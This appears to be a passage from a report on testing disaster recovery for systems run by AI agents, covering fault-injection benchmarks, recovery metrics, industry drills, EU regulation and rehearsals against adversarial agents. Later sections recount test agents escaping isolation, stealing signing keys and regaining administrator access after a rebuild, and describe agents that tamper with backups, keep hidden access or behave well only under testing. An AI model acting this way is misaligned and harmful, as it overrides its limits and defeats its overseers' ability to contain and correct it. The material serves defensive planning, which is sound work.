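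Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) chose the faults for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* from public bug reports. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The team used a language model to sort 57,240 discussions from 1,774 MCP software projects by what had failed and for how long, and two researchers checked a sample of 117. The team then injected faults in the same proportions, using 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two sizes of one open model. Two-thirds of the 1,350 runs were controls.

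Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, as judged by another language model. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, but the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

The fall in score partly reflects the choice of faults. In the team's mixture, 91.3% of faults were permanent, meaning that the tool kept failing however often the agent called it. People report lasting bugs more often than brief glitches, and Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture a stress test. If a task can't be done without the broken tool, the right response may be to say so and stop. Giving a plausible answer without proper evidence from the tools is worse, and agents did this in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, although it was almost as common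 in the control runs.

### Faults that do not look like faults

Several studies find that agents handle incomplete or incorrect data badly. Such data may look normal, whereas a crash or an error message shows the agent that something is wrong. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed about 92% of tests in which a tool openly failed, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. In the AgentChaos tests, cutting a reply short did the most damage, but diagnosis correctly identified this fault only 4.3% of the time.

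Messages between agents have the same weakness. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 tests of agents working in groups. Of the failures that could be fully traced, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The figure was 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

Such faults matter for recovery because the damage grows until someone notices it. If the shop's order tool drops delivery dates from its answers, the agent may treat hundreds of orders as late without producing an error. A test should inject incomplete and out-of-date data as well as crashes, and should time how long an alarm takes to go off.

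How agents are arranged can limit the damage from a fault. Zhou and colleagues found that groups with an alternative path for information succeeded in 53.0% of tasks despite faults, while agents arranged in a chain succeeded in 3.3%. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) reports that designs in which agents go back and check earlier work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused chains to collapse. These results measure task success, so a second path may help agents finish a task without repairing the damage already done.

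### Finishing the task does not mean undoing the damage

In these benchmarks, recovery usually means that the agent finished its task after a fault. In Gupta's flight example, the checker verifies that the named passenger has a confirmed reservation on the right flight. An agent that had also booked the passenger on a second flight by mistake would still pass. AgentChaos mostly uses programming, general knowledge and mathematics problems, where a wrong answer has no outside effects to undo.

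The way these tools create faults also hides duplicate actions. When Gupta's fault injector produces a timeout, it returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is always safe. Iannillo and colleagues' injector likewise produces explicit errors without contacting the real tool. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that, in practice, a timeout doesn't show that an action failed. An agent that retried every timed-out call would do well in Gupta's benchmark but could refund the shop's customers twice.

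To catch this, the test has to let the action take effect and then discard the reply, as Xu's did. The checker must also look for unwanted changes. Gupta's definition allows this because the checker takes both the starting and the final state of the system. A stricter rule would require the change the user asked for and reject all others.

To test whether recovery undoes damage, the shop could copy its database, plant 100 false "late" marks and 10 wrong refunds among the genuine records, and run its recovery procedure on the copy. It would then count the false marks and unresolved refunds that remained, and the genuine records that had been lost. The score would not include whether the agent could finish its next task.

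### When a recovery score looks stable because everything fails

Even a test designed to measure recovery can produce the wrong number. RecoveryBench starts agents from saved states in which an earlier attempt at a task has failed, and compares ways of continuing. Running such a comparison twice and checking whether the same action comes out best is one way to judge its reliability. This measure is called set agreement.

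Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who were not involved in the crash study above, show in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* why high agreement can be meaningless. They tested three models from the GPT-5.6 family (Luna, Terra and Sol) on 12 failed states. Each model could retry, check the current result or hand over to a replacement agent. They ran every combination of state, model and action eight times, for a total of 864 episodes.

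When each action had one try per comparison, Luna's pairs of comparisons agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh attempts. In every pair that agreed, all three actions failed both times and so tied for best. This is likely when success is rare. If each action succeeds 1% of the time, the probability that all three fail in both comparisons is 0.99⁶, or about 94%.

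Xu and colleagues also prove that more tries can't fix the measure. Compare two actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time with two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time:

| Result of one try each | A: 90%, B: 80% | A: 20%, B: 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Both succeed | 72% | 2% |
| Both fail | 2% | 72% |

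In both columns, A wins 18% of the time, B wins 8%, and they tie 74%. Someone who saw only the winners could not tell a good pair of recovery actions from a bad one. The proof exchanges successes and failures, which turns one pair into the other while leaving the difference between A and B unchanged in every round. The two pairs therefore remain indistinguishable to that person after any number of rounds.

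Choosing models and actions by agreement gave a success rate of 1.3%, while choosing by average result gave 6.5%. In separate planning tests, agreement fell to about a fifth of its original level as the number of tries rose from one to four, but success stayed near 76%. Agreement therefore doesn't reliably indicate success.

In 487 of the 864 episodes, the model failed to follow the test's procedure, so most attempts never reached the final check. The 1.4% therefore should not be read as a general success rate for these models. These failures do not weaken the case against set agreement, which counted them as evidence of stability.

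Xu and colleagues recommend publishing agreement alongside the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the success rate of the chosen action in fresh attempts, and the overall success rate. For the shop, the most useful result to report would be a count, such as "19 of 20 crashes ended with one refund and a correct record".

### The danger of injecting faults into live systems

An experiment on a live system can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Gupta says fault injection for agents belongs only in testing before deployment. AWS similarly recommends finding weaknesses "while the environment is safe to break".

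Netflix's engineers argue for injecting faults in production because some failures appear only when the whole system is running. For example, a service may return a temporary error that a cache wrongly stores and serves to other users, even though each part passes its own tests. Netflix can't reproduce its entire system elsewhere, and even a complete copy would differ in details such as how simulated customers behave. The engineers also argue that the faults will happen eventually, perhaps at night when few engineers are available. Experiments are less risky when they affect small groups of users, run during working hours and stop early if problems appear. When an event is impractical to cause, Netflix simulates it. For instance, it redirects requests as though an Amazon region had failed.

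Not everyone has adopted Netflix's principle of running chaos experiments in production. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found fewer sources on production experiments than on defining normal behaviour or making a prediction.

These replies are weaker for agents that act on the outside world, because a stop condition prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. When Netflix ends its bookmark experiment, viewers can use their bookmarks again. If the shop's experiment makes the agent pay customers twice, ending it does not bring the money back.

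The shop can estimate that harm beforehand. If its agent issues 200 refunds an hour, the experiment covers 5% of customers, and staff need 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, then about

200 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 2.5 refunds

will be at risk. If the average refund is $40 and each is paid twice, the shop loses about $100. This is an average, and a burst of refunds could exceed it, so the payment tool should also enforce a fixed maximum that the agent cannot change. The calculation doesn't work for harm that is unacceptable even once, such as emailing a customer's address to a stranger.

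### Which faults must stay in a replica

The choice between the live system and a replica depends on the worst action the agent could take after the fault. For the shop, a reasonable division would be:

| Fault | Worst likely result | Where to inject it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes before calling a tool | A customer waits | Live, for a few customers |
| A tool that only reads data is unavailable | The agent guesses instead of stopping | Live, if staff approve every action |
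| The payment company's reply is lost after a refund | A double payment | Replica first, then live with a fictitious customer |
| Order data are incomplete or out of date | Refunds and emails go to the wrong people | Replica |
| A rollback restores an approval that the agent has already used | The agent repeats a deletion | Replica |
| The permission check or refund limit is switched off | Losses without a known limit | Replica |

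The second row needs care because a failure to read data can still lead to a harmful action. Iannillo and colleagues saw agents give confident answers without evidence from their tools, and the shop's agent might decide on a refund without such evidence too.

The replica needs the same isolation as a restore drill, and credentials that the live system rejects. Before injecting any faults, the team should try to send a message and a payment from the replica and confirm that neither gets out. These precautions are enough for accidental faults, but an agent that works against recovery may look for a way out of the replica.

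A test on a replica can also give the wrong result when the fault depends on an outside company. The payment company's test mode may reject a repeated refund ID, while its live service deletes the ID after a day and then pays the refund again. The shop can check this safely by sending one small refund to its fictitious customer, waiting longer than its longest plausible outage, and sending the same request again.

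## Game days and disaster-recovery exercises

Even if the shop's software handles every injected fault correctly, a real recovery can stall because the only manager authorized to order a rollback is on a plane. PocketOS spent most of its two-day recovery finding someone at Railway who could restore its data. Technical tests miss such delays because they start after someone has decided to act.

To find delays in a recovery, a team has to rehearse it with the people who would carry it out. The team learns who may order a rollback, whether anyone can reach that person or a deputy at two in the morning, whether engineers can log in when the main network is down, and whether the written steps still match the system.

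### From discussion to real failover

| Exercise | What happens | What the team can learn | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Staff talk through an invented incident | Who thinks they may decide; which steps are missing or out of date | Whether logins work, and how long each step takes |
| Simulated failure | Staff respond to staged alerts and do the work on a copy of the system | Whether they can follow the steps, and how fast | Whether the live system has the same permissions and dependencies |
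| Real failover | Engineers switch off part of the live system, and staff move its work elsewhere | Hidden dependencies, and how the spare copes with real load | How they would handle a kind of failure that nobody has staged |

For teams that run AI agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter and a full drill every six months. A break-glass runbook is a set of written steps for use only in emergencies. In the full drill, staff carry out the manual procedures outside production. AWS claims that the full drill catches everything the tabletop exercise misses, which is too optimistic for a drill on a test copy.

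A real failover is often less disruptive for an agent than for a data centre. The shop could switch off its support agent on an ordinary afternoon and have staff answer customers. Replies would be slower, but the shop would find out whether staff still know how to issue a refund by hand.

### GameDay at Amazon

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter whose official title was Master of Disaster, created GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report on one of his talks, describes the exercise as injecting large-scale faults across critical systems to make the company more resilient.

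Robbins started by telling the whole company that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when. Staff usually had a few months to remove weak points. Then his team cut the power to a real facility and let people follow their normal procedures. For one exercise, he scripted a simulated fire minute by minute and phoned the operations team with updates, posing as facilities staff.

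Some of these exercises also disabled the monitoring tools that should have alerted staff to the failure. Others shut down management systems needed for recovery. Nobody had known about these dependencies before the power went off.

A good result is harder to interpret when the team had months of notice. A team that passes after preparing for a quarter has fixed real faults, which is the purpose of the exercise, but it might do worse in a failure it did not expect. John Allspaw, who ran GameDays at the online marketplace Etsy, argued on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2011), that the drills also do not reproduce the mental load of a real failure, when engineers are trying to make sense of something unfamiliar.

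### DiRT at Google

Google's reliability engineers started a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan, who ran it for years, describes it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). An event involves hundreds of people for several days, and the organisers bar some experts and leaders from helping.

In one scenario, an earthquake struck near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers shut down a data centre that ran internal systems and cut off the headquarters campus. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that the outage had disabled. The system for approving internal requests moved to another site without trouble, but nobody could use it because everyone with the authority to approve requests was in Mountain View, and only they could change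 the list of approvers.

The scenario also tested an emergency communications plan, which told staff to join a conference call. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line held only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else. Each repair allowed the next exercise to reveal another fault, which is a good reason to repeat an exercise after a failure.

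A third fault was that staff did not know where to find Google's written procedure for emergency spending. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed a large amount of diesel for its generators, and the usual approvers at headquarters were unavailable. The staff found an employee willing to put the six-digit bill on a personal credit card.

The shop could easily have the approvals problem if its plan names a deputy who can order a rollback but the payment system accepts the order only from the manager's account. A tabletop discussion would miss this if everyone assumed the deputy had permission.

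DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue. To limit the damage, technical staff from several teams review each test, which must come with a plan for undoing it, and a command centre monitors all tests in progress. If a team already knows its service would fail a test, the organisers record the failure without causing the outage, but they record a pass only after running the test.

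### What Facebook's drills prepared, and what they left out

Facebook, now Meta, began its "storm" drills after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The hurricane did not damage its data centres in North Carolina and Virginia, but SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that engineering leaders realised the next one might.

*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes the software Facebook built to move work out of a failing data centre. Facebook uses it at least weekly to run a drain test, which redirects users' requests and some internal work from one data centre to others as fast as is safe. Every quarter, the company runs a storm test, in which it also stops copying data to the chosen data centre and cuts that centre off from the others.

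Facebook's first drain tests covered only web servers, took more than 10 hours and were repeatedly interrupted. By 2018 it could move all user-facing traffic out of any data centre in under 40 minutes. Staff used the same runbooks in more than 100 real failures over four years. When damaged cables cut one data centre's network capacity by over 85%, they moved most user traffic out in about 17 minutes and everything else within about an hour and a half.

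Facebook staff sometimes moved traffic away from a fault before finding its cause. After a faulty setting crashed the search software in one data centre, they detected the problem in 2 minutes, moved the traffic away in 7 and found the cause in 20. Facebook estimated that moving the traffic first shortened the effect on the service by about 60%. The same order suits an agent that is doing damage, with operators stopping it before they investigate.

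Returning work to its original location caused more trouble than moving it out. In one test, engineers restored web traffic at minute 55, but a service it depended on stayed off until minute 375, so errors continued for more than five hours. After a network failure, a storage system began catching up at over 10 times its usual rate and left too little capacity for other services. An exercise that ends once the spare has taken over would miss both faults.

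Facebook originally hoped to automate the whole response to a failure, but Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that reproducing operators' judgement in software would have made the system far too complex. Operators can therefore skip steps and override checks during a real failure, so the tests give them practice as well as checking the software.

The method assumes that a disaster affects only some data centres. That assumption failed in Facebook's October 2021 outage, which cut off all the company's data centres at once and left nowhere to send the traffic. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have blocked the faulty command but had a bug, and that the company's separate emergency route into the network was also down.

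The storm drills had never covered such a loss, but they helped with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have put equipment at risk, from electrical systems to caches. Staff had practised raising the load gradually, and the services returned without another systemwide failure. This is the company's own assessment, and the company told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add to its published account.

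A team can't foresee every cause of failure, but it can practise the steps common to most recoveries, such as reaching the systems, agreeing who decides, and restoring work in stages. It should also ask what would happen if all its spares failed together. Facebook could have discussed that question in an afternoon, but a discussion might not have revealed that the emergency route would fail too.

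### A time limit for deciding

People often lose time in an incident deciding whether to stop, because the evidence is unclear and stopping is expensive. OpenAI set a time limit for this decision in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models accessed outside systems during internal testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's more capable models during training and testing with tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams "are expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

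eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the process halts immediately at that point. OpenAI's own wording leaves the pause to people, who must answer the page, agree that they cannot clear the alarm, and know how to stop the run. An exercise can time all of this, from the page to the model's last action.

If both half-hours run in full, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the decision. The shop's agent issued 400 wrong refunds in two hours, so at that rate it would issue another 200 in an hour. The limits also exclude any time before the monitors detect a problem and the time the pause takes.

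The rule's main strength is that staff do not have to prove harm before they stop a run. They may still be tempted to call an alarm false, because a pause delays expensive work. To test this, an organiser could send the teams a mixture of real and false alarms, all with ambiguous evidence, and count both the real ones they dismiss and the false ones they pause for. If every alarm were real, a team that always paused would get a perfect score. OpenAI's post gives no measured response times.

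### A worked exercise: six hours of slightly wrong changes

Suppose the shop also has an agent that tidies customers' delivery addresses. Since 08:00 it has edited 300 addresses an hour and removed the flat number from 40 of them each hour. The shortened addresses look valid, and the agent has reported no errors. By 14:00 it has made 1,800 edits, 240 of them wrong, and 45 parcels have left with incomplete labels.

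The usual alarms would not go off, so the first warning would come from customers. AWS suggests that staff switch to manual work when, for instance, "agent error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes", but this agent's error rate is zero because every edit succeeds.

The exercise runs on a copy of the shop's systems, isolated as it would be for a restore drill. A script makes the edits, then keeps making 40 wrong ones an hour until the team stops it. If that takes 30 minutes, the team has 260 addresses to repair.

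The roles are:

- The facilitator plants the errors, keeps a sealed list of them, releases information and can end the exercise.
- The incident lead decides when to stop the agent, which moment to return to and when to restart. The usual lead sits out, so a deputy has to do it.
- The recovery engineer restores the addresses, and should be someone who did not build the backup system.
- The agent engineer withdraws the agent's permissions and looks for the faulty instruction.
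- The operations lead keeps parcels moving without the agent.
- The observer writes down when the team made each decision and what it knew at the time.
- Another colleague plays customers and the courier company.

The players know that an exercise will take place, but not what has gone wrong. The facilitator releases the facts in stages:

| Time | What the players learn | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
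| 14:00 | A third customer complains that a parcel came back as undeliverable | Notice the pattern and raise an alert |
| 14:10 | The usual lead does not answer, and the agent's report shows no errors | Put the deputy in charge and stop the agent |
| 14:30 | Security staff lock the company login because the agent had access to it | Find the offline instructions and use the emergency accounts |
| 14:40 | They see 20 of the agent's edits; the earliest wrong one is from 11:00 | Work out when the errors began |
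| 15:15 | Since 08:00, 35 customers have changed their own addresses | Restore without erasing those changes |
| 16:15 | The courier can redirect 30 of the 45 parcels | Identify all 45 and contact the other 15 customers |

The 11:00 edit is meant to mislead the team, since the errors began three hours earlier. If the team rolls back only to 11:00, 120 wrong addresses will remain. The facilitator should let this happen so that the team has a chance to find the mistake when it verifies the result.

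Checking a few edits from each hour may not be enough to find the true start. In the first hour, 40 of 300 edits were wrong. A team that checks 10 at random has a 23% chance of finding no wrong ones and concluding that the hour was clean. It would have to check 31 to bring that chance below 1%. Searching all the edits for addresses that lost their flat number is better, but this works only if the team's log keeps the old values.

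The next trap is that restoring the whole 08:00 copy would erase the changes the 35 customers have made since then. The team has to reverse only the agent's edits, and it must keep the customer's version of any address that the agent shortened and the customer later corrected.

Meanwhile, the warehouse still has to send 60 parcels an hour. If two employees can each check 20 addresses an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 50 parcels by 17:00. Printing the labels unchecked would clear the backlog but continue the harm, so the operations lead has to choose between finding more people and telling some customers to expect a delay.

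| Step | Deadline | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 14:30 | The script's next batch of edits, due at 14:35, changes nothing |
| Choose a recovery point | 15:15 | The deputy approves 08:00 and can point to the evidence for it |
| Restore | 16:15 | The engineer has reversed the agent's edits using only the emergency accounts |
| Verify | 17:00 | No address on the sealed list is still wrong, all 35 customers' changes survive, and the list of 45 parcels is complete |
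| Carry on by hand | From 14:30 until the agent restarts | No parcel leaves with an unchecked address, and the lead knows the size of the backlog |

The team passes only if it meets all five conditions. It also has to keep the agent off until someone has corrected the instruction that caused the errors and tested the correction. If the team misses a deadline, the observer's notes should show what caused the delay. A restore that finishes at 16:40 needs one fix if the copying was slow and another if nobody could find the emergency password.

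Every message should carry the word "exercise", and real incidents must take priority. In one test, Google shut down a building that housed its paging system. When the test ended, thousands of delayed alerts arrived together, and staff could not tell which were real.

The first run can be held in the afternoon, with staff told in advance. Later runs should use different conditions, or staff will just repeat what they remember. The facilitator could start the incident at 02:00 without notice to see who answers the phone, or lock the company login at 14:05 so that the team has to stop the agent without it. AWS warns against keeping emergency instructions in a wiki that depends on the failed system, and locking the login early would show whether the shop has made this mistake.

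### Who has to run such tests

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has required financial firms in the EU to test their continuity and recovery plans since 17 January 2025. *Article 11*, the main provision (reprinted by Advisera), requires these tests at least once a year and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyber-attacks and switchovers to backup systems in their tests. Firms must also test their crisis communication plans.

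Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* reproduces a separate requirement to test backup and restore procedures "periodically". A firm that restores backups on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source. For smaller firms under a simplified regime, Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* gives a testing interval of at least once a year.

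A European Union delegated regulation under DORA sets more detailed rules, which cover much of what an exercise with people can test. Firms must use severe but plausible scenarios, challenge the assumptions behind their plans, and check that staff can respond. Their plans must allow for key staff being absent, be easy to reach in an emergency, and state what counts as a successful recovery. Firms must report any deficiencies to their management body. Central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers, must recover critical functions within two hours. The largest firms also face tests by simulated attackers.

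These duties apply to computer systems in general, so they should cover an AI agent that a bank uses for a critical function. If the bank replaces the agent's model, it may have to test its plans again, depending on whether the change counts as substantive. The European Commission proposed amendments to DORA in November 2025 (marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2025), so firms should check the wording in force.

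The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires less. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can, where appropriate, halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 15, backup and fail-safe plans are one possible way to make such a system robust. Neither article requires anyone to test a rollback. The shop is not a financial firm, and its address-tidying agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so neither DORA nor these two articles would require the shop to run the exercise.

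## Rehearsing recovery against an agent that works against it

The faulty script in the address exercise kept making the same mistake until someone stopped it, but it didn't tamper with the backups or create a spare login for itself. An adversarial agent might do both. Such an agent is either misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or hijacked, meaning it follows instructions an attacker planted in something it read.

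A disk is no more likely to fail the day after a backup job breaks than on any other day, but an agent that can read the job's error messages could wait until the job breaks to cause damage. A long record of recovering from accidents is therefore weak evidence about recovering from such an agent.

| What the agent might do | Why an ordinary drill misses it | What defenders have to check |
|---|---|---|
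| Delete or alter backups | The drill starts from a backup that staff already have | Whether any credential within the agent's reach can change a copy |
| Keep its access after a restore | Staff check the data, not who can still log in | Whether old keys, accounts and scheduled jobs still work |
| Corrupt data slowly | The imagined failure is usually sudden and recent | Whether a clean copy still exists by the time someone notices |
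| Behave well during a test | Staff recover from little or no damage | Whether they could recover from the worst the agent could do |

Restoring an agent can help an attacker. *ACRFence* describes an attack in which rolling an agent back makes a used approval valid again.

### What ransomware attacks do to backups

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. A victim with good backups need not pay, so criminals who use ransomware have long had a reason to work against recovery. Hendrik de Bruin of the security company Check Point told ITWeb that attackers increasingly target the backups before they encrypt anything else. They encrypt or delete the copies, or corrupt the catalogues that record what each backup contains.

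Most figures on attacks against backups come from companies that sell protection. Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust* reports that 96% of organisations hit by ransomware in the previous two years said attackers had targeted their backups at least once. Object First, which sells backup storage, sponsored that research. *Data Backups Targeted in 94% of Ransomware Attacks* (2024), from the security vendor Halcyon, relays an earlier survey that counted attempts and successes together. Neither percentage shows how often attackers succeeded. In the earlier survey, 67% of organisations with compromised backups paid the ransom, against 36% of those whose backups were safe. Attackers who reach the backups have probably done more damage elsewhere too, so the backups may not explain the whole gap.

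In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 1,214 of the organisations surveyed had data encrypted. Of these, 66% used backups to get data back, 48% paid the ransom, and 2% got nothing back, so at least 16% must have both used backups and paid. Sophos, which sells security software and services, doesn't explain this overlap or give a figure for attacks on backups. Some backups may have been incomplete, and some victims may have paid to stop the attackers from publishing stolen files.

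Recovering only some of the data is a weak standard for success. In the *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) from Veeam, which sells backup software, 90% of organisations were confident of meeting their recovery time targets, but only 28% of ransomware victims had recovered fully. *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 39% of victims had recovered at least three-quarters of their data, based on a survey of 700 people by Object First and the research firm Omdia.

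The same survey asked about immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete, even with an administrator's login. Of the technology leaders, 93% called them essential, but only 16% said they had them. Companies that sell such storage have an incentive to publicise this gap. The shop can check whether its own backups are immutable in a few minutes by using its most powerful login to try to delete one it doesn't need.

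### How long OpenAI took to clean up after its own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for answers to the security test they were taking, not trying to defeat recovery. They still got past one rebuild within two days.

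OpenAI published a technical report with times for most of its response. The package server in the table is an internal machine that supplies software libraries to other programs.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the agents' first administrator access on the package server until responders opened an incident | 26 June to 5 July | 9 days |
| From opening the incident until a rebuilt server was online | 5 to 6 July | 5 h 26 min |
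| From the rebuild until agents reached the internet again | 6 to 8 July | 46 h 50 min |
| From the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data until OpenAI suspected its own agents | 11 to 20 July | 9 days |
| From a new alert until responders began stopping the test runs | 19 July | 5 h 34 min |
| From that alert until OpenAI's teams reported all workloads using that model family shut down | 19 to 23 July | 4 days |
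| From that alert until OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model | 19 to 29 July | 10 days |

The compromise went unnoticed for the first nine days even though a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down, and the people repairing it noticed accounts that should not have existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs.

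The rebuild on 6 July is the most useful part for planning a rehearsal. Engineers removed the shared login that the agents had used and blocked the routes they had exploited. Nearly 12 hours later, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so a check at that point would have passed. But the agents could still connect to the server, and they got out again through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

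On 13 July, agents stole the key the server used to sign login tokens. Anyone who holds such a key can create a new administrator token at any time. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found the key material in a readable part of the server's storage and made themselves administrators again. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so it had not tried to clean up. Any clean-up would have had to find the files containing the key material. A search for malicious programs would have missed them because the agents didn't need to leave one running.

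In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised, and began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, the cloud service that ran its containers, a database and the storage. OpenAI later removed the package server from that research environment. It doesn't say when the rebuild ended. The clean-up continued into August, when many workloads were still paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

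Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and checked that its published packages were clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

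Hugging Face used language models to analyze the attack log in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own machines. A rehearsal would have revealed those refusals before a real attack.

Outside checks on the clean-up are limited. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, before the clean-up started, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

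### Setting up the rehearsal

The team starts by listing the permissions it assumes the agent has. For the shop's support agent, these are its tools, every credential in the files it can read, and everything those credentials give access to. This list may still be incomplete. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a store that nobody had meant them to open, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The shop should therefore rehearse twice, once with the permissions it knows about and once assuming that the agent also controls the machine it runs on and every service it shares with other programs.

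Either a script or a separate team then plays the agent. A script does the same damage every time, so the shop can repeat the exercise after fixing a fault. A team is better at finding gaps that nobody thought to script. It should not include the people who run the backups, because they would tend to attack the parts they have already secured. In either case, the attacker keeps a sealed list of every change it makes, because the scoring depends on it.

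A real model can also act as the adversarial agent, but it needs much stronger containment than a script, so a script is the sensible choice for most teams. OpenAI's test environment was also meant to be isolated, but the agents got out through a supporting service. A replica for this exercise should share no service with the live system and contain no working credentials, and someone outside it must be able to switch it off.

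Once the defenders notice the attack, they must quickly stop every copy of the agent and suspend the automatic deletion of old backups, since the oldest backup may be the only clean one. Stopping every copy requires an up-to-date list of where the agent runs. OpenAI's extra version turned up six days after its teams had reported everything shut down.

Next they rebuild on fresh machines, using only copies and credentials that the agent could not have reached. The software needs the same care as the data. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted item in the package server's store with their own version, though the company found no sign that anything had run it. A team that rebuilds from such a store could reinstall the attacker's software, so it should fetch packages from their publishers and compare the hashes.

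### Finding the last clean copy

Suppose the shop's agent starts altering stock records on day 0. It changes 4 of the 20,000 records each day, and someone notices on day 45, when 180 are wrong.

| Backup schedule | Oldest copy on day 45 | Last clean copy | Work to replay or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, kept for 30 days | Day 15 | None | No clean starting point |
| Weekly, kept for 90 days | Between day −45 and day −38 | Between day −7 and day 0 | 45 to 52 days |

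All 30 daily backups contain wrong records, even though they may load perfectly and pass every drill. The weekly backups go back far enough to include one from before the first bad change, 45 days ago. In the worst case, a weekly backup ran just after that change, so the team has to use the one from a week earlier, which is missing the last 45 + 7 = 52 days of work.

Let *D* be the number of days before someone notices, *I* the interval between backups and *R* the time the shop keeps them. A clean copy is certain to exist if

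*R* ≥ *D* + *I*,

and the team has at most *D* + *I* days of work to replay. The daily schedule copes with a delay of up to 29 days and the weekly one with up to 83, although the weekly one needs only about 13 copies instead of 30. It makes sense to keep both, because the daily copies limit the loss when someone notices quickly.

Investigation also uses up retention time. If the shop noticed on day 80 and needed five days to work out when the first bad change happened, the last clean copy could be 92 days old by then, and the system would have deleted it two days earlier.

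The other way to satisfy the inequality is to make *D* smaller. Suppose the shop picks 100 stock records at random each day and compares them with a source the agent cannot edit, such as a warehouse count. On day *t* there are 4*t* wrong records, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is about (1 − 4*t*/20,000)¹⁰⁰. Multiplying these daily chances and subtracting the product from 1 gives an 88% probability of catching at least one wrong record by day 14 and 99% by day 21. The daily backups would then still include a clean copy. This works only if the agent can't predict or learn which records the shop will check.

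A rehearsal of this case doesn't have to last 45 days. The attack team can load a series of old backups into the replica and plant the changes in each copy from day 0 onwards, with 4 changes in the first, 8 in the next, and so on. The defenders then have to find the last clean backup in the series. They should not rely on any date or log entry that the agent could have edited.

### Replaying legitimate work

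Restoring the clean copy leaves the shop up to 52 days behind, or 26,000 orders at 500 a day. If software can re-enter two orders per second, it needs about 3 hours and 37 minutes. If 1% of the orders conflict with a corrected stock record and a person spends three minutes on each, those 260 orders take 13 hours. As in a restore drill, the team disconnects payments and email first and reconciles with the payment company afterwards.

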